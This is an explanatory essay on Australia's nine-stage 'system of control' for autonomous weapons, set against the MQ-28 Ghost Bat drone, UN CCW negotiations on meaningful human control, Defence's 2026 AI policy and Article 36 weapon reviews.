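# Australia's "system of control" for autonomous weapons and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat

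## Background: the aircraft, the UN talks and the meaning of control

In 2019, Australia told the United Nations how humans could control a weapon without approving each shot. Its "system of control" treats human control as a chain of measures across a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to the orders under which a force fights. The person who approves a particular attack, if there is one, is one link in that chain. People can now check this argument against the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat jet that Boeing is developing for the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). The aircraft first flew in 2021. It shot down a target drone with a missile in December 2025, and Boeing announced its first bomb release on 1 December 2026.

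### The Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian arm designs and builds the MQ-28 in Melbourne. It is the first Australian-designed combat aircraft in more than half a century. It first flew on 27 February 2021 at Woomera, South Australia. At 11.7 metres, it is about two-thirds the length of an F/A-18F Super Hornet, one of the crewed fighters it has flown with. Szondy (2026), in *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*, gives its range as 3,700 km, farther than from Sydney to Perth. A single small turbofan takes it to about Mach 0.9, fast enough to keep up with fighters. Ground crews can swap the whole nose for one with different equipment inside, so the same airframe can scout, carry out electronic warfare or fight.

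Contracts cover 18 aircraft. Eight are Block 1, which Boeing treats as development test aircraft and plans to retire. Nine are Block 2, with a simpler wing and a better navigation system, and one is the first Block 3. The Australian Government announced the latest funding, about A$1.4 billion, on 9 December 2025 in *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). It includes contracts for six of the Block 2 aircraft and the Block 3 prototype. The RAAF plans to have the aircraft in service in 2028.

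Block 3 will be heavier and better armed. *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a wing 25 per cent larger, a maximum take-off weight of 12,000 lb (5,400 kg) and internal room for two AIM-120 air-to-air missiles or four small guided bombs. Boeing also plans a communications link that works beyond line of sight. The link matters for control as much as for range, because a person can approve or stop an attack in flight only while connected to the aircraft.

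The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed aircraft that works with crewed ones, a type known as a collaborative combat aircraft or loyal wingman. It can carry extra sensors and missiles for the formation and fly where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. The Australian Government describes its purpose as "increasing the lethality and survivability of existing crewed platforms". This works only if the crew can leave most of the flying to the machine, because a fighter pilot who had to steer two Ghost Bats by hand while flying a jet would probably be worse off than with none. The aircraft therefore needs some autonomy, and the argument is over which functions that autonomy extends to.

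### Flying, carrying out a mission, choosing a target

The word "autonomous" covers abilities that have little to do with one another. An aircraft has autonomy in flying if it can take off, hold a course and land without anyone moving the controls. Airliners have had much of this ability for decades, and it has not been a concern under the law of war. Autonomy in carrying out a mission goes further. A person sets a task, such as patrolling an area or reaching a certain point undetected, and the software plans the route and timing and adjusts them when conditions change. Autonomy in selecting and attacking a target means that the system itself chooses which object to strike, and strikes it.

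Reports often fail to distinguish autonomy in flying or carrying out a mission from autonomy in deciding to attack. The summary at the top of Szondy's article describes the Ghost Bat as "autonomously dropping" its bomb in the test over California. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, give more detail. The aircraft flew itself to a release position while limiting its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorised the engagement, and the aircraft released the weapon and landed itself. The aircraft therefore flew and carried out at least part of the mission autonomously, but a person made the decision to attack.

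Governments have mostly concentrated on the attack. By 2019 they generally agreed that target selection and engagement were the two critical functions, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. They also agreed that autonomy is a spectrum, with no obvious line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapon systems are therefore usually described as weapons that, once someone activates them, select and engage targets without further human action. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, objects that the user of such a weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike,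 or when and where.

The separation is useful but incomplete, because an aircraft that chooses its own position and points its own sensors also affects what its operator sees. A person can make the final decision to fire and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the target.

Two common phrases describe that person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, because they are busy or have lost the link, only the second arrangement allows the aircraft to fire a missile. Both phrases describe only the last stage of an attack. They leave out earlier decisions, such as an engineer limiting what the software may classify as a hostile fighter or a commander setting the boundaries of the patrol area.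 Australia argues that such decisions are human control too.

### What the law of armed conflict asks for

A force must comply with international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, whichever arrangement it chooses. Three of that law's rules matter most for an armed aircraft.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A radar contact 80 km away could be a bomber or an airliner that has strayed from its route, and the attacker has to tell which before firing.

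Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an enemy drone is flying over a town, and shooting it down could drop wreckage on houses. A commander may be able to justify that risk if the drone is about to guide missiles onto an airbase, but the risk is much harder to defend if the drone is unarmed and on its way home.

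The rule of precautions in attack requires the people responsible to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed. For example, a crew might hold fire until a second sensor confirms the first, then break off if the contact starts transmitting an airliner's identification code.

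None of these rules mentions a person who approves each shot. They bind people who plan an attack as well as people who carry it out, which helps Australia's case. But applying them depends on facts that can change in the minutes before a missile hits, as with the airliner's code. A decision made at the design stage cannot account for such a change unless the machine can recognise it or a person can still step in.

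### How the UN talks work

This argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties. It is a framework treaty whose protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Every CCW party may take part in the group, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend.

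From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as delegates went through it line by line. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), restates the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under this draft, states must not make or acquire any that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

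The group decides by consensus, without a vote. A text passes if no state objects, so each state in effect holds a veto, and the wording tends to move towards what the least willing government will accept. This happened at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting hour by hour. The account is not neutral, since Løvold writes from Lex International, a Geneva group that criticised the opponents of negotiations. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and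 restrictions.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and left its legal form to be decided later. The article also cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That number would have mattered much more if the conference made decisions by vote.

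In September 2026, after years without a shared definition, the expert group agreed on a "working characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair, In den Bosch, explained that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, an aircraft that can select and engage targets alone would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even if its air force always keeps a person in the loop.

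In den Bosch also distinguished a "specific group of targets" that personnel have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. On this explanation, a weapon falls within the characterization only if it chooses targets from a class. A Ghost Bat crew might pick the targets itself by ordering an attack on four aircraft it has just marked on its display, whereas an order to attack any enemy fighter inside a given block of airspace would leave the choice to the system. A crew could give either order in a few seconds.

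### Why "meaningful human control" became the disputed phrase

Most governments have talked about "human control" since the discussions began. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out control in name only, such as when a person presses a button without understanding what will follow. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) says meaningful control depends on the weapon as well as the person, because the system must be adequately predictable and reliable.

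Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, take the phrase to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human. Some states instead hold that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The difference matters to an air force. If control means constant decision-making, a Ghost Bat with a human only on the loop would probably not qualify. Under the contextual view, it might be acceptable over empty ocean but unacceptable near an air corridor.

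The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control". In 2019, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount, its delegation had the stand-alone phrase "human control" removed from the group's report. Australia was also a critic of the term. The American alternative came from a Defense Department directive that required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped that standard, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

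In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and by 2025 most states had accepted it. In September 2026 the wording changed again, to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer came directly before "control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate said that Greece preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the words do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important but said that states should decide its forms for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations.

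In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the substance mattered more than the specific term for control. It was more concerned that drafters had deleted a duty to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. The United States and Russia also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That deletion directly affects the person who approves a shot. A state could accept any of the proposed terms for control and still resist both duties.

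Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment, while the United States argues that they are useful ways to comply with the law but are not themselves legal requirements. Bruun and colleagues also report that India and Israel questioned whether states would have to show control and judgment during design, deployment and use alike. The group's 2019 guiding principles allow for human–machine interaction "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", but the governments that adopted them could not agree on how much control each stage needs. Australia offered its system of control in that debate.

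## What Australia told the UN

Australia submitted its working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the expert group in March 2019. Delegates were discussing how people already control weapons with some autonomy, such as air defence systems, mines and loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), the group's guiding questions covered human involvement with weapons "over different stages of their life cycle". In response, Australia described how its military acquires and uses any weapon, and argued that the same process could keep autonomous weapons under human control.

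The paper also supported a position that Australia had held since the group first met: a ban would be premature.

### The case against a ban

In November 2017 Australia told the group's first meeting that it was too early for a "sweeping prohibition" of autonomous weapons. Its statement, which the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva published as *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), also warns that cheap autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and that people could easily convert civilian technology to military use. Inspectors would find the technology hard to trace because it needs no special materials.

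Australia's preferred safeguard was Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Australia explained its procedure to the group in an August 2018 paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*.

According to Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), reviewers of an autonomous weapon look for any treaty or customary rule that prohibits or restricts it. They then compare its expected use with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They must also consider the operators, who must understand the weapon's limitations and be reasonably confident about how it will behave before deploying it.

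Such reviews are a sensible response to the fear that Australia itself might field an unlawful weapon. They do little about the spread of cheap weapons, a concern Australia raised in the same statement, because an armed group that buys drones online will not carry out a legal review.

Australia gave more reasons for caution a year later in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), a statement from its Permanent Mission in Geneva. It said that governments had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, that few understood how militaries might use the technology, and that some doubted such weapons existed or ever would. Australia also thought the talks had neglected possible benefits, such as fewer civilian casualties.

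Australia said in the same statement that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". If so, militaries have their own reasons to avoid them. The claim is plausible for a weapon that nobody can control, but less reassuring for one that usually works. A commander who is losing a war might find a drone very useful if it identifies its targets correctly nine times out of ten, but the errors would still matter legally.

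Australia asked the group to spend more time on how modern militaries exercise control in practice, and its 2019 paper addressed that subject. As Devitt and Copeland quote it, the paper concludes that if states uphold their existing legal obligations, "there is no need to implement a specific ban" at this time.

In 2015 an Australian Senate committee that had studied unmanned platforms said it was not convinced that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. According to Devitt and Copeland, the committee recommended that Australia support international efforts to set up a regulatory regime.

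### How the nine stages work

Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains the system of control using the example of a rifle. Sanders is a legal scholar who served for decades in the Australian Army as a signals officer and legal officer. A soldier controls the rifle when firing it, but people who are not there have already constrained the shot. The government decided to buy the rifle, and other people checked that it performs as expected and that this performance meets legal standards. Instructors taught the soldier how to use it and what it cannot do, and orders limit when and how the soldier may fire.

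The 2019 paper, as quoted by Digital Watch, describes a system that "incrementally builds upon itself". Each stage is supposed to work within the limits set by earlier stages. Devitt and Copeland list nine stages.

Suppose the army wants a gun to protect an airbase from mortar shells. The crew would have only seconds to react, so the gun has an automatic mode in which it fires without approval. *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), a planning document for the Australian Defence Force, cites existing air defence systems with similar self-defence modes, which engage any target that meets preset criteria unless an operator overrides them.

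The gun would go through the stages in this order:

1. *Legal and policy framework.* The government decides what it wants its forces to be able to do, within Australian and international law. Sanders puts defence white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies here, because they guide what the military buys and the broad settings in which it might use it. A recent addition is the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), whose first requirement is lawfulness. For the gun, this stage produces a stated need to protect airbases and a set of laws that the designers must respect.

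2. *Design and development.* Engineers and the officials who commission them decide what the weapon can do, where it should work, how its operators will interact with it and what safeguards it will have. They might program the gun to fire only at small objects that follow the arc of a shell, which would exclude airliners. The testers then receive a specification, along with some limits that are already in the software.

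3. *Testing, evaluation and review.* Testers measure how reliably the gun tells shells from other objects, and record where it fails. Lawyers use the results in the Article 36 review. Somebody also has to decide how good is good enough. Sanders points out that this is fairly easy for a bullet, which either lands close enough to its target often enough or does not. An autonomous weapon must also recognise its targets and, in some cases, work out when to abort because something else has come too close. If the gun sometimes mistakes a light aircraft for a shell in heavy rain, the lawyers might approve it for clear weather only.

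4. *Acceptance, training and certification.* The military decides whether to take the gun into service and who may operate it. The weather restriction now has to appear in the manuals and the training course, or the crew will know nothing about it. This stage produces a certified weapon and certified operators.

5. *Pre-deployment selection.* The government and senior commanders give guidance for a particular operation, and planners choose which weapons to send. They might leave the gun at home if the airbase is in a place with a long rainy season. If they send it, the commanders of the operation have to decide how it may operate there.

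6. *Weapon use parameters.* Those commanders set the limits for this deployment. If there is a village to the east of the base, they might block the gun from firing in that direction so that its rounds do not fall on houses. Their limits can be stricter than the conditions in the legal review, but they should never be looser.

7. *Pre-deployment certification and training.* The crew practises with the settings it will use on the operation, including the blocked direction, and its superiors certify that it is ready. Operators who took the basic course years earlier might otherwise expect the gun to cover the whole sky.

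8. *Strategic and military controls for the use of force.* The government approves the deployment. Commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives, which tell the crew when it may use force and against what. These orders might allow an officer to turn on the automatic mode only after radar has detected a launch.

9. *After-action evaluation.* Once the gun has fired, the military compares what happened with what should have happened, using its records of who decided what. Sanders describes a feedback loop from this evaluation to all the other stages. If the gun hit a friendly drone, engineers might change the software, lawyers might review the weapon again, and commanders might restrict the automatic mode in the meantime.

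The list has no separate stage for firing. Firing falls under the controls for the use of force, and the rules of engagement may or may not require a person to approve each shot.

According to Sanders, the process can take decades, so many of the people in it will never meet. They pass on most of their limits in documents. If the software blocks the gun from firing east, that limit holds even when the crew forgets about the village, but a warning about heavy rain works only if the operator has read it and remembers it while shells are arriving. Sanders adds that little of this was new in 2019, since it is mostly how a modern military already buys and uses weapons.

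### Why nobody would have to approve each shot

The rifle comparison shows that many people share control of a weapon, but it still has a soldier at the end. Australia's position on autonomous weapons goes a step further. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanitarian law requires attacks to satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it does not require a person to make every relevant decision at the moment of attack.

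2. People can make some of those decisions beforehand, by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and when.

3. The limits from earlier stages still apply at later ones, so control accumulates.

4. For some weapons in some places, the accumulated limits can prevent unlawful attacks about as reliably as a person who approves each shot.

Conclusion: in those cases, an attack can be lawful even if no person is involved at the moment of release.

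Sanders concludes that, with appropriate design choices and deployment controls, a fully autonomous system could carry out lethal strikes lawfully "without human intervention past the decision to deploy the system". This is a claim about what is possible. Judging whether a given weapon qualifies would require its test results, its legal review and the orders for its use.

Australia is right about the wording of humanitarian law, but governments disagree about what the law implies. According to the United Nations (2019) summary of that year's discussions, many delegations thought only humans can comply with humanitarian law. Australia could accept that statement and still reach its conclusion, since in its view humans do comply, but at an earlier stage. Delegations also disagreed about whether existing law could deal with every challenge that autonomous weapons might raise.

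Deciding beforehand is easiest when the important facts stay the same. A mortar shell heading for an airbase is a lawful target at any time of day. But destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal in the evening and nothing by morning, if the enemy has retreated across it overnight and refugees have started to use it. Sanders notes that proportionality is not a mathematical calculation, and that the military value of a strike changes with the wider situation, the time and the place.

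Her example of how the system of control would handle this is a limit, set during programming or deployment, that would prevent the weapon from striking in situations where those factors cannot be adequately assessed.

With this reply, the argument still holds, but it covers fewer cases. A military that applied the limit strictly would probably use autonomous attacks against incoming shells, or against warships far from civilian traffic, and rule them out in most towns, but under a loose reading the argument would permit nearly anything. So a lot depends on who decides that a situation is simple enough, and on what evidence. The nine stages include several points for making that decision, but they don't set a standard for it.

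The idea that control accumulates is ambiguous. It could mean that every stage needs adequate control, in which case excellent testing would never make up for poor supervision during an attack. It could also mean that more control at one stage makes up for less at another. An army that has tested its gun thoroughly and blocked it from firing in dangerous directions could then let it fire unsupervised. Australia has to rely on the second meaning, at least for some weapons, to conclude that nobody has to be involved at the moment of release.

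That trade seems reasonable for the airbase gun, but testing can only make up for some kinds of supervision. Even if tests can show that the gun recognises helicopters in 999 cases out of 1,000, the crew can't learn from them that a rescue helicopter is about to take off from the village. Either someone has to tell them in time, or the earlier limits have to be strict enough that they don't need to know.

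Vine expects adversaries to build systems that observe, decide and act at machine speed, and concludes that Australia will need robotic and autonomous systems in many roles, including lethal ones. Vine's scale of human control therefore extends beyond "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" to "human starts the loop". At this level, a person sets the start and end parameters of a task and lets the system finish it without further supervision, within an ethical framework and Australia's legal obligations. Commanders would choose the level of control based on the mission and the risk they could accept.

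Communications are another reason. Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* quotes Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, who does not think a human in the loop is the final answer to the ethical problem. Baker notes that this arrangement needs a reliable link to the weapon. An enemy would want to jam that link, and a force that must approve each shot would then have to hold its fire. Under the system of control, the force might have authorised the weapon in advance to continue within limits.

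Australia presented its two papers as part of a larger argument that no new treaty is needed. According to Vine's concept, in a passage that Devitt and Copeland quote, the papers were an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law is "sufficient to regulate current and envisaged weapon systems". The claim that some autonomous attacks can be lawful does not establish that existing law is sufficient. Even if Australia carries out all nine stages carefully, other countries may not, and Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews.

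Australia implicitly acknowledges this problem by saying a ban is unnecessary *if* states uphold their obligations. An opponent of a treaty can reply that a government that ignores the existing rules would ignore new ones too. That is probably true of the worst offenders, but the argument is weaker for governments that want to follow the law and interpret it differently, since a treaty could give them a common standard.

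### What the supporters of binding rules propose

Austria, Brazil and Chile were already asking for such a standard in 2018. They proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument to address the legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns, according to a document list compiled by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

By March 2019, delegations held a wide range of views. Digital Watch reports that Japan considered meaningful human control impossible for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted states or individuals to answer for violations, as they do with conventional weapons. Many European delegations saw meaningful human control as the only way to comply with humanitarian law. One delegation suggested a political declaration, which would set out principles such as human control and accountability without creating a treaty.

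Russia reached a conclusion closer to Australia's. It argued that existing law limits automated weapons adequately, and that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use them. But Russia credited much of their lawful use to the technology, because it expected greater automation to make weapons more accurate and reduce unintended strikes on civilians. Australia credited the people who design, test and limit the weapon. A state could accept Australia's account of control and still want a treaty that requires such control, but this would be harder with Russia's account.

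*Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, by the campaign group SafeGround, sets out a more detailed plan. It calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

The regulations that treaty supporters want are often close to the stages of Australia's system of control. Some would require commanders to limit how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it can make. Commanders would also have to be able to adjust, interrupt or deactivate the weapon if it moved outside the circumstances they had assessed. An Australian commander could already set these three limits as weapon use parameters, but a treaty would make them compulsory for Australia and every other country that joined.

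The airbase gun would probably be acceptable under either approach because it attacks objects, it stays in one place, and its crew can turn it off. A drone that searches for enemy tanks for six hours after losing its radio link would fail a rule that someone must always be able to deactivate the weapon. It might still be acceptable under the system of control if it had performed well in tests and its commanders had confined it to an empty stretch of desert.

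The proposed ban on targeting people raises an ethical question as well as a legal one, because some people would object to a machine selecting human targets even if it never made a mistake. Sanders thinks the system of control could also address social and ethical decisions about what to delegate to machines. Each government would presumably make those decisions for itself, whereas campaigners want a common answer.

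Australia accepts complete bans on some weapons. In a working paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting, Australia (2025) recalls its "unwavering commitment" to end the suffering that anti-personnel mines cause, and its support for the convention that bans them. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine attacks without anyone's approval at the time. Armies can control mines earlier by mapping and fencing their minefields, but the governments that joined the convention decided this was not enough. An autonomous weapon that can tell a soldier from a child would avoid one of the main objections to mines, but the mine ban shows that a long chain of earlier controls does not automatically make a ban unnecessary.

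### Australia's position since 2019

In 2020 Australia, like many other governments, submitted a national commentary on the expert group's guiding principles. Before the Review Conference of December 2021, SafeGround called the Australian delegation's recent comments in the talks disappointing and grouped Australia with Russia.

Australia then began to put forward texts with its allies. In 2022, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, it proposed principles and good practices for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Japan took part despite its doubts in 2019 about fully autonomous lethal weapons. Proposing good practices allowed the governments to work together without first settling whether a person must be involved at the moment a weapon is released.

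In 2023 the same six countries and Poland submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The full title refers to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Australia was now supporting a text that included prohibitions, which was a change from 2017. But prohibitions based on existing law mostly rule out weapons that a state could not lawfully use anyway, so they were compatible with the system of control and would have required very little change from a government that already followed the law.

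Australia also voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not start treaty negotiations, so voting for it did not commit Australia to a binding instrument.

Australia continued to specialise in legal reviews. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes an August 2024 working paper in which Australia told the group about expert meetings it had organised on the legal review of autonomous weapons. The review is probably the most important part of the nine stages, because that is when somebody has to compare a machine's measured performance with the law.

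By 2025 both Australia and its critics were frustrated with the CCW. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) acknowledges some progress on weapon characteristics, human control and ways to reduce risk, but says the CCW group had been unable to reach a meaningful outcome. It attributes this to a small number of states abusing the consensus rule.

Australia made a similar complaint in its November 2025 working paper. The annual CCW meeting had shrunk to a single day for agreeing a procedural report, and Australia demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". It was still convinced that the convention could deal with new weapons technologies, and it praised the Dutch chair of the expert group. It promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome but did not say whether that outcome should be binding.

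The November 2026 Review Conference also left that question open when it gave the expert group two more years. The extension kept the talks in the forum Australia prefers.

During those two years, Australia will find it harder to argue that a prohibition is premature. In 2018 it pointed out that governments had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and that some doubted such weapons would ever exist. The expert group has since agreed on a working characterization, and Australia's planners wrote in 2020 that the country would need autonomous systems in lethal roles. Australia's main remaining argument is that existing law is enough if states follow it and control their weapons properly at every stage.

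That argument would fit easily with a set of voluntary good practices or a protocol that prohibits only what humanitarian law already forbids. It would be much harder to reconcile with a binding rule that a person must be able to intervene in every attack, because Australia could no longer rely on earlier controls when the link to a weapon fails.

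## Defence policy and weapons law

Australia's argument at the UN assumes that its officials carry out every stage of the system of control. A treaty requires one stage, the legal review of new weapons. For most of the others, officials follow orders and policies that the Department of Defence writes and can change. The broadest of these on artificial intelligence (AI) is the *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the department published in March 2026.

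The policy filled a gap left by the government's general AI policy, which took effect in September 2024 but explicitly excluded Defence and the intelligence agencies, according to The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026).

### What the 2026 policy requires

The policy applies to the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. It covers AI from the first research until Defence retires it, and it has three requirements:

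1. Officials must use AI lawfully. They have to comply with Australian law and with the country's international obligations, including humanitarian law and human rights law, at every stage.

2. They must follow five principles. An identifiable official has to be accountable, and officials have to consider the effects on people. The technology must be explainable, reliable and secure, and its design must let people detect and correct bias and unintended harm.

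3. They must control risks in proportion to the possible consequences. An armed aircraft should therefore get much stricter testing and supervision than a program that schedules repairs.

"Explainable" here means that people must be able to trace how the inputs relate to the outputs. If software on a Ghost Bat labelled a radar contact as hostile, someone should be able to work out which sensor readings led to the label. This is difficult with many kinds of AI, even for the engineers who built them.

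The policy contains no numbers. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a weapon, or a level of risk at which the decision has to go to a more senior officer or a minister.

The policy also defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, which may leave out some autonomous weapons. An airbase gun that fires at anything on the path of a mortar shell might only be following fixed rules, in which case the policy arguably wouldn't cover it. The legal review would still cover the gun, since it applies to every new weapon.

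### Who is accountable at each stage

Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an official answerable for it during its current life-cycle stage. When the capability moves to the next stage, for example from acquisition into service, a different official takes over and Defence must document the transfer.

If testers find that a drone's camera often confuses two types of aircraft at dusk, the Accountable Officer for acquisition must record this limitation, accept the risk and tell the next Accountable Officer before handing over. At handover, the officer must also explain how people are supposed to control the drone and where that arrangement might fail.

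The written handover is probably the policy's most useful contribution to the system of control. In 2019 Australia argued that each stage works within the limits set by earlier stages. This is only possible if people at later stages know those limits, and the handover makes someone responsible for telling them.

Civilian agencies also have "accountable officials", but the role is weaker. Under the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) policy, these officials are accountable for implementing it in their agency but are not automatically responsible for what the agency does with AI.

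It is less clear who the Accountable Officer would be during a mission. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who mostly acquire and look after equipment. They can delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable. So an official in Canberra might still be accountable for a Ghost Bat while a pilot thousands of kilometres away decides what it should attack. The pilot would also be accountable for that decision, because the policy holds all officials accountable for their own contributions. Accountability in this sense is different from legal responsibility for an unlawful strike.

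An Accountable Officer has to be a Defence official, so Boeing's engineers cannot hold that role. If the engineers know about a weakness in the Ghost Bat's software and do not report it, the official who accepts the aircraft will also accept a risk that nobody in Defence has assessed.

### Control measures and control models

The policy requires Defence to manage the risks of AI with layers of control measures, including testing, training, incident reviews and evaluation after an operation. Some measures must be in place at every stage. This approach closely resembles the system of control, but it also covers AI unrelated to weapons.

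The Accountable Officer must also make sure that each system has an appropriate control model, which describes how a user and the AI interact and how a person exercises control. The policy gives these examples:

- Direct human oversight and supervision, which includes both human in the loop and human on the loop.

- Human-machine teaming. The policy doesn't define this, but a fighter crew that gives a Ghost Bat a patrol task and leaves it to plan the route would presumably count.

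- Machine-machine teaming, which it also leaves undefined. Two Ghost Bats might divide a search area between themselves.

None of them is compulsory for weapons. The choice depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. Defence describes human judgement as "central" to lawful and responsible use, but the policy doesn't specify when a person has to exercise it. A commander exercises judgement both when approving a missile shot and when deciding the night before that a drone may attack any bomber in a certain area.

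The policy is therefore compatible with what Australia told the UN. It would also allow an Accountable Officer to require human approval for every shot from a Ghost Bat now and move to human-on-the-loop supervision a few years later, without a change in policy.

### How an Article 36 review works

Defence has less freedom over legal reviews, because Australia is bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A review goes roughly as follows:

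1. Someone recognises that a review may be necessary. Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Under the 2026 policy, personnel working on AI for a weapon must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) was more specific. It told them to involve Defence's lawyers at every formal decision point, and required a review of any new or "materially modified" weapon before it entered service. The instruction's stated period of effect ended in July 2023, but Defence has since described much the same rule to Parliament.

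2. The lawyers look for a specific ban. Review material that Defence released with the 2020 instruction lists 18 treaties and declarations, from an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. No treaty on the list specifically bans autonomous weapons, so an armed drone with an ordinary missile would probably get through this step quickly.

3. If there is no specific ban, they ask whether the normal or expected use of the weapon would comply with the general rules, as the ICRC explains in a factsheet on reviews. They consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, have indiscriminate effects or harm the natural environment. The AIM-120 missile that the Ghost Bat can carry has been in service for decades. What is new is the aircraft's software, and the way the aircraft and its operators divide the work.

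4. They compare the expected use with test results. For a bomb, the lawyers might need to know how accurate it is and how often it fails to explode. For an armed drone, they might also ask how often it misidentifies aircraft, whether this gets worse in bad weather or under jamming, and what it does when it loses its link.

5. They advise whether the weapon is lawful, and under what conditions. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that the lawfulness of military AI often depends on the circumstances, so a good review should identify the conditions for lawful use instead of giving a single yes or no. In one of the national procedures that SIPRI (2017) compiled, reviewers who find that a particular use is prohibited put this in their advice and recommend doctrine and training to match.

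6. If the weapon changes later, someone decides whether it needs another review.

The lawyers reviewing the weapon could impose strict conditions, but they would need a legal reason for them. If humanitarian law does not require a person to approve each shot, as Australia argues, they cannot require such approval merely because they would prefer it. They could require it if tests showed that the drone could not reliably distinguish its targets alone.

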